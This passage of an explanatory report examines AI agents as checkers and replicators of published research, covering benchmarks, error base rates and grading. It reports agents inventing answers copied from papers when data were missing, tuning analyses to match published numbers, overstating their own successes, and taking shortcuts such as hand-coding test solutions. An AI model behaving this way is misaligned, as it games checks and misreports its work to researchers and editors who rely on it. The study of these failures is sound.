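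The error counts are also dated, but the gap between the human-only and AI-assisted teams still matters. The two groups were about equally good at reproducing results, yet the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the claims). They may have relied on ChatGPT for work they would otherwise have done by reading the code. The trial can't establish that, and participants received co-authorship regardless of performance, so some may not have tried very hard. Still, a journal that measured only reproduction rates would have concluded that adding AI did no harm.

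Human-only teams also missed most of the known errors. The average team across the three groups missed 85%, and AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, which implies that human-only teams missed about 78%. A defender of substitution could fairly say that an agent need not find every error to do better than three researchers working for a day.

The AI-led teams had no clear tendency to report more nonexistent errors, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. False reports were rare because many of these teams reported no errors at all.

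### What newer models can do

Error detection has improved a great deal since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often AI checkers find known errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of them. About 18 months later, in February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July one of OpenAI's models found 99%.

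That last figure comes from papers with one error each, and detection gets worse when a paper has several. The benchmark also covers only the kinds of error in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's classification, which they expect to revise. The checkers attach a confidence score to what they find, but the scores are not reliable enough for a journal to use them to send only the doubtful cases to human reviewers.

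Reproducing numbers is further from solved than the results from political science suggest. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* (2026) is a preregistered benchmark built from 16 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2025. All had passed the journal's own reproducibility check by human checkers. Two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, attempted 35 tasks from these papers. The benchmark divides each paper's results into targets, which are groups of values reported together, and a target counts as reproduced only if every value in it matches.

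GPT-5.5 reproduced 73% of the targets and Claude 70% when they had the authors' code. Both reproduced only about 40% when they had to write the code themselves. The agents could change file paths and settings in the authors' code, but could make no substantive changes until they had a complete set of results. After that, they could not adjust the analysis to get closer to the published values, which were visible in the manuscript.

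Because people had already reproduced these papers, most of the misses presumably come from agent errors or the scoring rule. The 73% counts a value as correct if it rounds to the figure in the paper. For over half the values, a stricter rule requires more precision than the paper gives. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 drops to 57% while Claude stays at 70%, so which agent scores higher depends on the rule. Two human reviewers still have to determine the cause of each miss. Each agent had only one attempt at each task.

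There are nearly 50 targets per paper, so few of these 16 papers would probably have earned a badge that required every target to match, although human checkers had approved them all. Xu and Yang's success rate is much higher partly because they count regression coefficients, which are easier to match than the mixture of tests, averages and figures in a psychology paper. They had also built their workflow by turning each recurring failure into a rule for later runs.

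Both the trial and this benchmark used results that people had already reproduced. They therefore measure how often an AI fails to reproduce a reproducible result, but not how often it would pass a result that it should reject.

### Discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles

*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports the largest exercise so far. The researchers ran their workflow on 4,452 replication packages from the five leading general economics journals, going back as far as 2000. It flagged at least one discrepancy in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

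The 78% figure counts articles that the workflow flagged, not errors that people confirmed, so it doesn't show that 78% of top economics papers are wrong. A single discrepancy is enough for an article to be flagged, and an economics paper with its appendix can contain thousands of numbers. Schwartz and colleagues also say that the workflow isn't meant to evaluate articles. They use reproduction partly to check that the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so some of the discrepancies may be the workflow's own errors.

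A smaller exercise gives some idea of how many flags might be serious. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on 100 random papers that the top five journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Refine, a company that checks research, reviewed them with several AI models, and a person then checked the results for serious errors. The review raised 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a serious error.

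If the same proportion held for the 4,452 articles, about 445 would have a grave error. Even if the workflow had flagged all of them, they would make up 13% of the flagged articles. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different papers and looked for different things. Many of the other flags will also be accurate, but a mistake like a misprinted coefficient in an appendix, though worth correcting, doesn't help an editor decide whether to believe the paper.

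Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much results depend on single observations, using a method that other researchers had proposed and tried on nine articles. In 963 of the 1,908 articles they tested, removing one unit of data, such as one person or one country, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, enough to double it or reverse its sign.

In the home-working study, no single employee could do this. If the 600 home workers have an average rating of 7.4, removing someone who gave a 0 raises the average by 7.4 / 599, or about 0.012. The published difference of 0.40 would grow by 3%. If the study had instead found a difference of 0.01 and concluded that working from home makes no difference, the same removal would change the estimate by more than 100%, but the conclusion would stand.

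So the number of fragile *conclusions* is probably well below 963. An estimate near zero can fail this test without anything being wrong, and a paper with fifty estimates has fifty chances to fail. A failure is more worrying in a study of 20 countries whose main result disappears when one country is removed. Someone has to read the paper to tell these cases apart.

### How many flags would be right

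False alarms are a problem even for an accurate checker, because most papers have no serious error. Let *p* be the share of papers with one, *s* the share of those papers that the checker flags, and *f* the share of sound papers that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is then

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose that 5% of papers have a serious error and that the checker is right about 90% of flawed papers and 90% of sound ones, so *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1. Out of 1,000 papers, 50 have a serious error, and the checker flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound papers. Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

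A journal that rejected every flagged paper without further checks would therefore turn away more than two sound papers for each bad one. Making the checker better at finding errors would hardly help, because even if it caught all 50, only 34% of the flags would be correct. To raise that share to 90% at the original catch rate, the checker would have to flag no more than about 1 in 190 sound papers.

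People could recheck only the 140 flagged papers. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 for reproducing one study at ten leading economics journals, so this would cost about $51,000, compared with $365,000 for all 1,000 papers. A second agent could also recheck the flags. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 81% of the flags it confirmed would be correct. The improvement would be much smaller if both agents misread the same unclear instructions.

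The results also depend heavily on who wrote the papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's group ran an AI checker on 1,000 economics papers written by its own AI system, and 842 had at least one severe error, according to the report Cowen quotes. The table applies the same 90% checker to three error rates. The 10% rate is Refine's figure for the top journals, and the 84.2% rate assumes the AI checker was right about the AI-written papers.

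| Share of papers with a serious error | Flagged, out of 1,000 | Flags that are right | Passed, out of 1,000 | Passed papers with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 32% | 860 | 5 (0.6%) |
| 10% | 180 | 50% | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 84.2% | 774 | 98% | 226 | 84 (37%) |

For human-written papers in good journals, a pass from this checker would be reassuring and a flag would need a second look. For the AI-written papers, almost every flag is right, but more than a third of the papers that pass have a serious error. If the checker replaced human checking, nobody would look at those papers again, and AI-written papers are the ones that people have least time to check by hand.

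Passing a faulty paper also does more damage than flagging a sound one, because nothing draws attention to the error. An author will complain about a mistaken flag, and someone will look into it, but an author has no reason to complain about a mistaken pass, and other researchers will build on the result.

The low figures in the last column assume a checker that finds 90% of serious errors. Re-running the code alone would find far fewer, and the faulty script in the misinformation study would pass every time. If re-running exposes only one serious error in five, and 5% of papers contain one, then 895 of 1,000 papers pass and 40 of those, or 4.5%, are seriously wrong. Without the check the rate would be 5%, so the journal would learn very little from it.

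A journal could have people audit a sample of the papers that pass, but small audits provide little information when errors are rare. In the table's first row, 5 of the 860 passed papers have a serious error. If people audited 100 of the 860 at random and caught every serious error in them, they would still have a 54% chance of finding none of the five. A journal with a steady flow of papers would need about 300 audits without a serious error before it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its passed papers have one.

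## Rebuilding an experiment from its written description

An agent that writes its own code from a paper's description does not inherit the bugs in the original code. In the misinformation study, someone working from only the article and the data would probably have used the right wave of the survey, found no detectable effect and asked why. Agreement between two separately written programs is much better evidence than agreement between two runs of the same program.

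The new code depends on the description instead, and descriptions have gaps. Suppose a paper leaves ten choices open, and a competent reader settles each one as the author did 90% of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance of matching the author on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Many choices hardly affect the result, so the real chance of reproducing it is higher, but re-implementations can often fail even when nobody has made a mistake. The new code will also repeat any fault that the paper describes accurately. If the home-working paper states that its regression leaves out salary, every re-implementation will leave it out too.

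### Filling in blank tables

Kohler and colleagues built a four-stage system that re-implements social science papers without showing the agent the published results.

1. **Extraction.** One language model reads the paper and writes up its methods, including the data sources, the filters, the construction of each variable and the regression behind each table. It has instructions to leave out all results, and a check looks for stray numerals in the table descriptions. Another model copies the published tables into a grid, and the system makes a second copy with every value and significance star blank. A model also picks out the least processed version of the data from the replication package.
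2. **Re-implementation.** An agent receives the methods description, the blank tables and the data. It writes one Python script per table to fill in the blanks. It may not open the paper or the original code, because agents in early trials often copied results they could see. One audit scans the files and web addresses that the agent used, and another looks for results typed straight into a script.
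3. **Grading.** A fixed program compares each cell with the published value. A cell gets an A if it is within 2% of the original, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%. Anything further off, or with the wrong sign, gets an E, and a missing value gets an F. The program averages the grades within each table and then across the paper.
4. **Tracing.** For each cell graded B or below, another agent reads the original code alongside the new code and looks for the difference that caused the discrepancy.

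For the home-working study, the agent would receive the survey file, the regression equation and a table with an empty cell in place of the 0.40.

For regression coefficients, the program also divides the difference by the original standard error. If the ratio is below 1.96, the new estimate is inside the original's 95% confidence interval. This measure can conflict with the letter grades. If the published estimate is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.12, a new estimate of 0.20 is 1.7 standard errors away and falls inside the interval, but it gets a D because it is half the published effect. If the standard error were 0.01, a new estimate of 0.43 would fall well outside the interval and still get a B.

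The confidence interval is also a lenient test here, because it allows for chance differences between samples, while the replication uses the same sample as the original. Two correct programs for the same standard regression should agree almost exactly, so a gap of even one standard error means the programs did something different.

### Results on 48 papers

Kohler and colleagues tested the system on 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had classified as fully reproducible. The papers contain 222 tables and 5,149 regression coefficients. Their original code averages more than 5,000 lines, and none of it is mainly in Python, so an agent could not simply reuse code it remembered.

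The agents were seven combinations of a model and a scaffold, which is the software that lets the model read files and run commands.

| Model and scaffold | Coefficients produced | Same sign as original | Within 2% of original | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 81% | 91% | 43% | 35 min |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 85% | 85% | 38% | 12 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | 84% | 85% | 32% | 12 min |
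| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 85% | 85% | 34% | 19 min |
| GLM-5, mini-SWE-agent | 76% | 80% | 30% | 24 min |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 84% | 79% | 23% | 24 min |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 80% | 78% | 21% | 8 min |

Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time. The three best agents' estimates fell inside the original confidence interval for over 70% of coefficients, and the best agent's did for over 80%. But these rates count only the coefficients that an agent produced. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced estimates for 81% of the published coefficients, so its estimates matched the sign of about 74% of all published coefficients and fell inside the interval for roughly 65%.

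GPT-5.4 ranked both first and last at matching signs, depending on the scaffold. It spent an average of 35 minutes per paper in OpenCode and eight in mini-SWE-agent. A journal that wanted to rely on such a system would therefore have to test the whole set-up, including how long the agent works before it stops.

With the best set-ups, more than 60% of tables and a slightly smaller share of papers received an A or a B. Agents do not seem far behind SCORE's human analysts, who reached 73% without the original code, although the standards differ too much for a close comparison.

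Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. For more than 80% of tables, the grades from the three runs differed by at most one step. The individual numbers were much less stable. In about half of the comparisons between two runs, the same agent's estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single mismatch may therefore disappear if someone reruns the agent.

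### Gaps in the description

The tracing stage found between 374 and 494 divergences per agent. The largest group came from papers that described their own code incompletely or wrongly. The second largest came from the agents' own mistakes, which were a fairly small share of the total for the strongest agents. Others came from missing data or the extraction stage.

One paper did not say which number stood for Democrats in its data. Claude Code assumed it was 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly chose 200. In another case, the paper reported an F-statistic without naming the type. Claude Code used the default in a Python library, but the paper's value came from a different version that a Stata command reports. GPT-5.4 identified the correct version and rebuilt it by hand.

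The papers were equally vague for both agents, but only one agent's guesses failed. The number of discrepancies that Kohler and colleagues attribute to a paper therefore depends partly on which agent reads it. A strong agent that guesses well is useful for checking a result, but it can hide gaps in the paper's description.

The category also combines two different problems. A paper may say nothing about a choice, or it may describe one analysis while the code performs another. The second problem matters most to a checker looking for errors. Kohler and colleagues suggest treating the code as the authoritative record of what the researchers did, with the paper explaining why. But a checker that always sided with the code would treat the misinformation study's use of the wrong variable as a flaw in the paper's description and leave the false conclusion uncorrected. They also suggest using agents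 to point out where paper and code disagree, which avoids this problem.

The language model GPT-5.4 did the tracing and assigned the causes. It also powered three of the seven agents, so the split between the papers' faults and the agents' faults is provisional.

### PaperBench and its variants

Re-implementing a machine learning paper usually takes longer, because the agent may have to train models as well as analyse data. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents can rebuild 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, without the authors' code. The OpenAI team worked with each paper's authors to write a rubric that breaks the replication into small requirements, with 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. A score of 30% means that an agent met 30% of the requirements, after weighting, not that it replicated 30% of the papers.

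The best agent in the original test, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. GPT-4o scored 4.1%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*. Eight doctoral students scored 41.4% after 48 hours, though on only some of the papers. The agents wrote code quickly in the first hour and then made little progress. Most stopped early because they wrongly thought they had finished or decided they could not solve a problem. The students started more slowly but kept improving.

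Scores had risen by April 2026, but not dramatically. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reported 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 33.7% for the researchers' own system, AiScientist, with the open model GLM-5. AiScientist's agents keep their plans, experiment logs and diagnoses in shared files, so that an agent returning to a problem can see what others have tried. Removing the shared files lowered the score by 6.4 points. Results also varied a lot between papers, with GPT-5.5 scoring 57.1% on its best paper and 1.5% on its worst.

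Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists far higher PaperBench scores on the card for its Qwen3.8 model: 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. Better models alone are unlikely to explain such a jump. The scores probably come from Code-Dev, a cheaper variant of the benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that Code-Dev grades the code without running it or checking any results. High Code-Dev scores would show that agents can write code that appears to implement a paper, but not that the code produces the paper's findings.

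### Papers with and without released code

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, measured how often agents could reproduce a paper's result using whatever its authors released. They selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one target number in advance, taken from the least resource-intensive experiment that supports the main claim, and decided how close an agent had to get. One target was 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of images.

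| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so stronger agents would probably do better. People working without the authors' code have done much better. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 project that reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers (64%) this way, though its targets and limits were different.

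The fall from 41% to 15% may exaggerate the effect of missing code, because the groups contain different papers. Papers without released code may also have vaguer descriptions or more complicated experiments. AutoExperiment, a benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by deleting different numbers of functions, up to five, from the working code of the same four papers. However, four papers are too few to represent a field.

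Unsuccessful attempts in RECLAIM used an average of 29% of the time available, so a lack of computing time does not explain most of the failures. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In successful attempts that required rebuilding, the agent usually checked the rebuilt part against a published figure before starting a long run.

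The workflow in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) requires the agent to record its targets, assumptions, runs and comparisons. The agent can mark a target as matched only after the stored evidence passes a set of tests. All twelve runs in the study reached completion, which is encouraging, but the number is small, and a run counted as complete if it passed the workflow's own tests.

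An agent cannot resolve every problem by being more careful. For seven of the RECLAIM papers, the released model's documentation or settings file contradicted the paper, so an agent could not follow both.

### Training an agent to replicate

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of replication tasks so they could train an agent on them. Their collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, a model blanks out one figure in the paper, and the agent has to recreate it by running the experiment. The agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor. This is often too little for the original experiment, so the agent must design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

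The resulting agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters. Falck and colleagues trained it on 242 machine learning tasks and held out 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks. The held-out results are the better guide to how it would handle new papers. On those tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

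Faraday can hand coding work to GPT-5.5, so the result means that a small model trained to direct GPT-5.5 does better than GPT-5.5 does alone. This direction helped in one task, where the agent had to train a neural network to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, the coding model tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

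Claude took a similar shortcut on a paper about an agent that learns skills and then applies them to new tasks. Claude wrote the skills by hand, including ones that solved the test tasks, so its experiment never tested whether learned skills transfer. A check of the final figure alone might have missed this. Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest lead, so the examples do not show how common such shortcuts are.

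The smaller experiments limit what a replication can show. Falck and colleagues showed one of Faraday's attempts to an original author, who said the substitute problem was "probably too easy". A match on an easier problem is weak support for the original claim. Some effects appear only at full scale, so a failure on a much smaller model is also only weak evidence against the claim.

### Beyond machine learning

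In many sciences the agent also has to use specialised simulation software, where a program can run without errors and still model the wrong physical system. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 93 tasks in areas such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. Each task is to reproduce one key experiment from a published paper. The agent can see the published values, but it must submit a workflow that regenerates the evidence. The graders delete all the agent's earlier output, run the workflow in a clean environment and score only the results of that run.

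The best of ten agents, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, earned 59% of the available credit on average, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks. No agent passed on 71 of the tasks. Scores varied widely by field, averaging 84% in computational materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters.

Wu and colleagues scored each attempt on building the model, running it, and validating the result, which includes processing the output and showing that it supports the claim. The agents averaged 63% on building, 62% on running and 43% on validation. Of the attempts that scored at least 80% on both building and running, only 17% were full reproductions. On a task about a device that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for validation. Other attempts produced no usable evidence, for example because the workflow used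 saved results instead of computing new ones.

*PRBench* (March 2026) found a similar pattern in 30 physics papers. Several agents understood the methods reasonably well but failed to reproduce the data accurately. The best system scored 34% overall, and no agent completed a single reproduction from start to finish. PRBench tested older models, but the PaperBenchX results from October suggest that the difficulty remains.

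### Grading the attempts

Kohler and colleagues could grade with a fixed program because their targets were numbers in tables. Such a program always gives the same numbers the same grade, however well the report is written. But it cannot distinguish differences that matter from those that don't. Many of the largest errors in their study appear to come from units, for instance when the paper reports dollars and the data file contains cents. The program records a failure in such cases, even though a person would recognise that the results agree.

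The machine learning benchmarks mostly use a language model as the grader, because grading often means judging whether code faithfully implements an idea. The usual measure of agreement with people is the F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's positive verdicts that people agree with and the share of people's positive verdicts that the grader also gives. The original PaperBench grader scored 0.83 on individual rubric items, and RECLAIM's scored 0.82 on whether an attempt had reproduced the result.

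RECLAIM's grader confirmed 73 reproductions. If its human graders had also confirmed 73, an F1 score of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on 60. The grader would have confirmed 13 attempts that people had rejected and missed 13 that they had accepted. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing agents, but being wrong about roughly one in six confirmed replications would be a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a particular paper.

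Agreement is lower on which attempt is better. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank several attempts at the same task and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, the chance that two rankings put a random pair of attempts in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Comparison | τ | Same order for a random pair |
|---|---|---|
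| Two runs of the AI grader | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| AI grader and a human expert | 0.19 | 60% |

Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which their grader disagreed most with a simpler one, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Still, the grader's judgments agree with each other much more than with people's, and they could be consistently wrong. The grader also supplied the reward in Faraday's training, so part of Faraday's lead may come from learning to fit this grader's scoring. In a separate comparison, human experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the comparison included only cases where the grader had already rated Faraday clearly ahead.

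Grades also depend heavily on which model does the grading and what evidence it can access. Salunkhe and colleagues report that changing the grading model raised the share of the AI-Researcher system's papers judged comparable to human work from 14% to 82%. They also describe MLReplicate, which graded 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. Its AI reviewer accepted ten of them, but human reviewers flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. MLReplicate did not check the underlying experiments. By contrast, RECLAIM's grader reads logs and saved outputs, treats the agent's report as unverified and can recompute the scores.

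Agents are poor judges of their own attempts. In RECLAIM, they reported 128 successes, while the grader confirmed 73. One model reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed ten of its attempts. The strongest model underreported its successes, listing 19 when the grader confirmed 27.

### What a failed replication means

When an agent's result differs from the published one, the difference alone does not show whether the agent made a mistake, the paper left something out, or the claim is wrong.

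In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, 100 have a coding error that changes the main result. If an agent's new code matched the published number for 60% of the sound papers, it might do so for only five of the wrong ones, because new code would rarely reach the same wrong number. The agent would then match 545 papers, and fewer than 1% of those would be wrong. It would fail to match 455, and 95 of those, or 21%, would be wrong. A match would therefore cut the chance of such an error from 10% to about 1%, while a failure to match would only about double it. A match would cut the chance by less if the agent shared the author's misreadings.

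Repeated attempts can help find the cause. If five agents work separately on the home-working study and all get about 0.05 instead of 0.40, either the original code contains an error or the paper omits an important step. If they get five widely different numbers, the description is probably too vague, or the agents are unreliable. When the original code is available, someone can compare it with the new code and find the line that causes the difference. They still have to decide which version is right. It is easy to decide whether to drop the "don't know" answers coded as 11, but whether to exclude people who work from home one day a week depends on what the study is about.

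In machine learning, the same code can give different results with a different random seed or on different hardware. In 76 of the RECLAIM attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell how many of these misses were the agent's fault, because nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers. They decided not to do this because it would have taken a lot of work and it would have been hard to confirm with every paper's authors what they had intended.

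PaperBenchX has less of this ambiguity because experts built a working reproduction of each experiment before any agent tried it, so the task is known to be possible even when an agent fails. People with doctoral-level expertise spent more than 1,000 hours building and checking the tasks, or about ten hours per task. A journal that receives a new paper has no such reproduction, and making one for every paper would remove the reason for using an agent.

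It takes less work to have people investigate only the failures. The organisers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, in which agents tried to reproduce conference papers, re-verified every case where an agent claimed to have shown that a paper was wrong. In the 1,000-paper example, people would have to examine 455 papers, about four-fifths of which would be sound.

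## Replicators that already know the published answer

A match between a new result and a published one is strong evidence only if the replicator produced the new result independently. Answer leakage occurs when the replicator is exposed to the published result before computing its own. The replicator may have access to the paper while it works. The request may reveal the answer, as in "confirm that working from home raises satisfaction". The paper, or an article about it, may also have been in the model's training data.

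Leakage can lead an agent to adjust its analysis until it matches the published result, rather than copy the result outright. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an author's code produces an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, but the author's paper reports 0.18 with a p-value of 0.03. The agent ought to report the discrepancy. If it has had access to the published result, it may instead change the control variables, drop part of the sample or redefine a variable until it gets 0.18. Each step can pass for reasonable analysis, and the final number does come from the data.

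An agent that tries enough analyses will probably find one that matches the published result. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of landing close to the published value, the chance of at least one match would be 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real chances are lower, but agents run many of them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code tested one hypothesis about immigration 20 times and produced an average of 53 estimates each time.

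Leakage can also make a checker look better while making it less useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 100 of them wrong, fewer than 1% of the 545 papers the agent matched were wrong. If the same agent could see the published numbers and matched 90% of the sound papers and half of the wrong ones, it would match 860 papers, but 50 of them, or 5.8%, would be wrong. A benchmark of sound papers would show only the rise in the agent's success rate from 60% to 90%.

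### With and without the paper

SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark built by Alizadeh and colleagues, can detect some cases in which an agent already knows the published answer, because it includes questions that the agent cannot answer from the data. It has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agent gets the original data and code, but not the title, the authors' names or any results files, and answers questions such as what a particular coefficient is. The researchers had run every package three times by hand and kept only results that matched the paper each time, so a wrong answer is the agent's error.

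In ten of the tasks, the package lacks the necessary data, so the correct answer is "No Data". One of these tasks is to find what share of Americans in a study cheated on at least one survey question, but the package contains only the German sample.

The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, three times each. Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the tasks, often because it could not install a missing package or correct a file path. Both agents recognised all ten cases of missing data.

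The researchers then repeated the test with the published paper in the folder, and once more with the paper and a prompt that encouraged the agent to agree with it.

| | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, missing data | Codex, missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| With the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| With the paper and a confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

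With the paper available, Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts (three runs of ten tasks) and Codex in three. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not compute it, even though the questions offered "No Data" as an answer.

On the 211 tasks that had a computable answer, Claude Code's overall accuracy rose from about 93% to 96%. Access to the paper may have helped it work out which script produced which table. But the published number is always the correct answer on these tasks, so copying it would also earn full marks, and the accuracy score can't show whether Claude Code did so.

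Cases with missing data make up only 5% of the benchmark, but missing data affected most of the papers that SCORE set out to check. An agent that uses the published figure when data are missing would report a successful replication in cases where nobody can check the result.

When agents have everything they need, they seem to compute the answer rather than copy it. In the immigration study, they also tried to reproduce 72 coefficients from an earlier paper on the same question. That paper mistakenly prints two significance stars on a coefficient that should have one. The agents' results differed from the paper on that marker in every attempt, including those with full access to the original materials, whereas copying the table would have reproduced the extra star.

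### Asking for agreement

An earlier version of *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, includes the full text of the confirmatory prompt. The agents were instructed to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones, which the prompt described as a way to report uncertainty openly. A well-meaning researcher could plausibly write a similar prompt.

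The last two rows of the table show the effect of the prompt, because both cover runs that included the paper. With the prompt, Claude Code did slightly better at recognising missing data, with two more correct attempts out of 30, and Codex did worse, with nine fewer. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the prompt made both agents worse, because they compare Claude Code's 70% with its earlier 100% and Codex's 60% with its earlier 90%. Codex's 90% comes from the runs with the paper, like all the confirmatory runs, but Claude Code's 100% comes from the runs without it.

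Having the paper is therefore enough to explain Claude Code's invented answers, while the prompt seems to account for most of Codex's. Ten tasks are too few to be sure of either finding. If Codex tends to make the same mistake on every run, its nine extra errors could come from just three tasks.

The prompt also had a benefit. When Codex had the paper, adding the prompt reduced the share of tasks it left unanswered from 12.2% to 0.5%. Pressure to produce a result makes an agent keep trying, which is useful if a file path is broken but harmful if the data do not exist.

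A similar request can change an agent's conclusion while leaving its estimates almost the same. In the immigration study, Claude Code and Codex, now running newer models, tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Given a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 2 of 20 runs that it does. Given a confirmatory prompt, which told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. Its estimates barely changed, but it interpreted them differently. Ten of its conclusions under the neutral prompt cited a rule it had set beforehand, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant, compared with two under the confirmatory prompt.

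Codex changed much less, from three supportive verdicts to five. The researchers also told each agent that it *believed* the hypothesis, without asking it to select supportive results. This had no detectable effect on either agent's average estimate or verdicts. So the instruction to select supportive results seems to matter more than an expectation about the result.

### Closer to the original than to other analysts

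The studies so far mostly concern re-running. Leakage is harder to detect in reanalysis, because the agent makes its own choices and there is no single correct number. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies, along with the paper and a dataset. They told it to choose one analysis, write the code and report the result, and not to copy any statistic from the paper. The agent analysed each study five times, and they averaged the effect sizes and took the majority verdict.

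Eleven studies produced no usable effect size. In the other 169, the agent reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its effect size was within 0.05 Cohen's d units of the original only 24% of the time. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 reached the original conclusions about as often, at 81% and 83%, and matched the effect sizes this closely somewhat more often, at 34% and 31%.

The 80% figure needs careful interpretation because an agent that always answered "same conclusion as original study" would score 100%, and the instructions listed that answer first. The instructions also gave the direction of each claim, so the agent knew which way the published result went before it opened the data, whatever else the researchers withheld.

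Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies for SCORE, which allows a direct comparison.

| | Agent | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 of the original | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 of the original | 65% | 66% |

The human 83% is a share of studies, whereas SCORE's own figure of 74% is a share of individual reanalyses.

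The agent's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the originals but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. If the agent and the human analysts were both finding out what the data show, their results should be similar. An agent that followed the published answer would produce this difference in correlations, but so would two other, more innocent causes.

The agent probably did not copy its effect sizes from the paper. When it had the full paper, 24% of its effect sizes fell within 0.05 of the original. The share was still 24% when the researchers removed the methods section, and 22% when the agent had only the abstract. An agent copying from the results section would have done much worse with only the abstract. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the agent used data from a later replication. It matched the original effect size less often in those studies, whereas a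 copying agent would have matched it just as often.

An agent may match the published result because it picks the standard analysis for the claim and dataset, which is often the one the original researchers picked. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the claim and the structure of the data guide the agent more than the methods section does, which would explain why the abstract served almost as well as the full paper. Such agreement does not come from leakage, but the agent can still repeat a mistake in the standard analysis.

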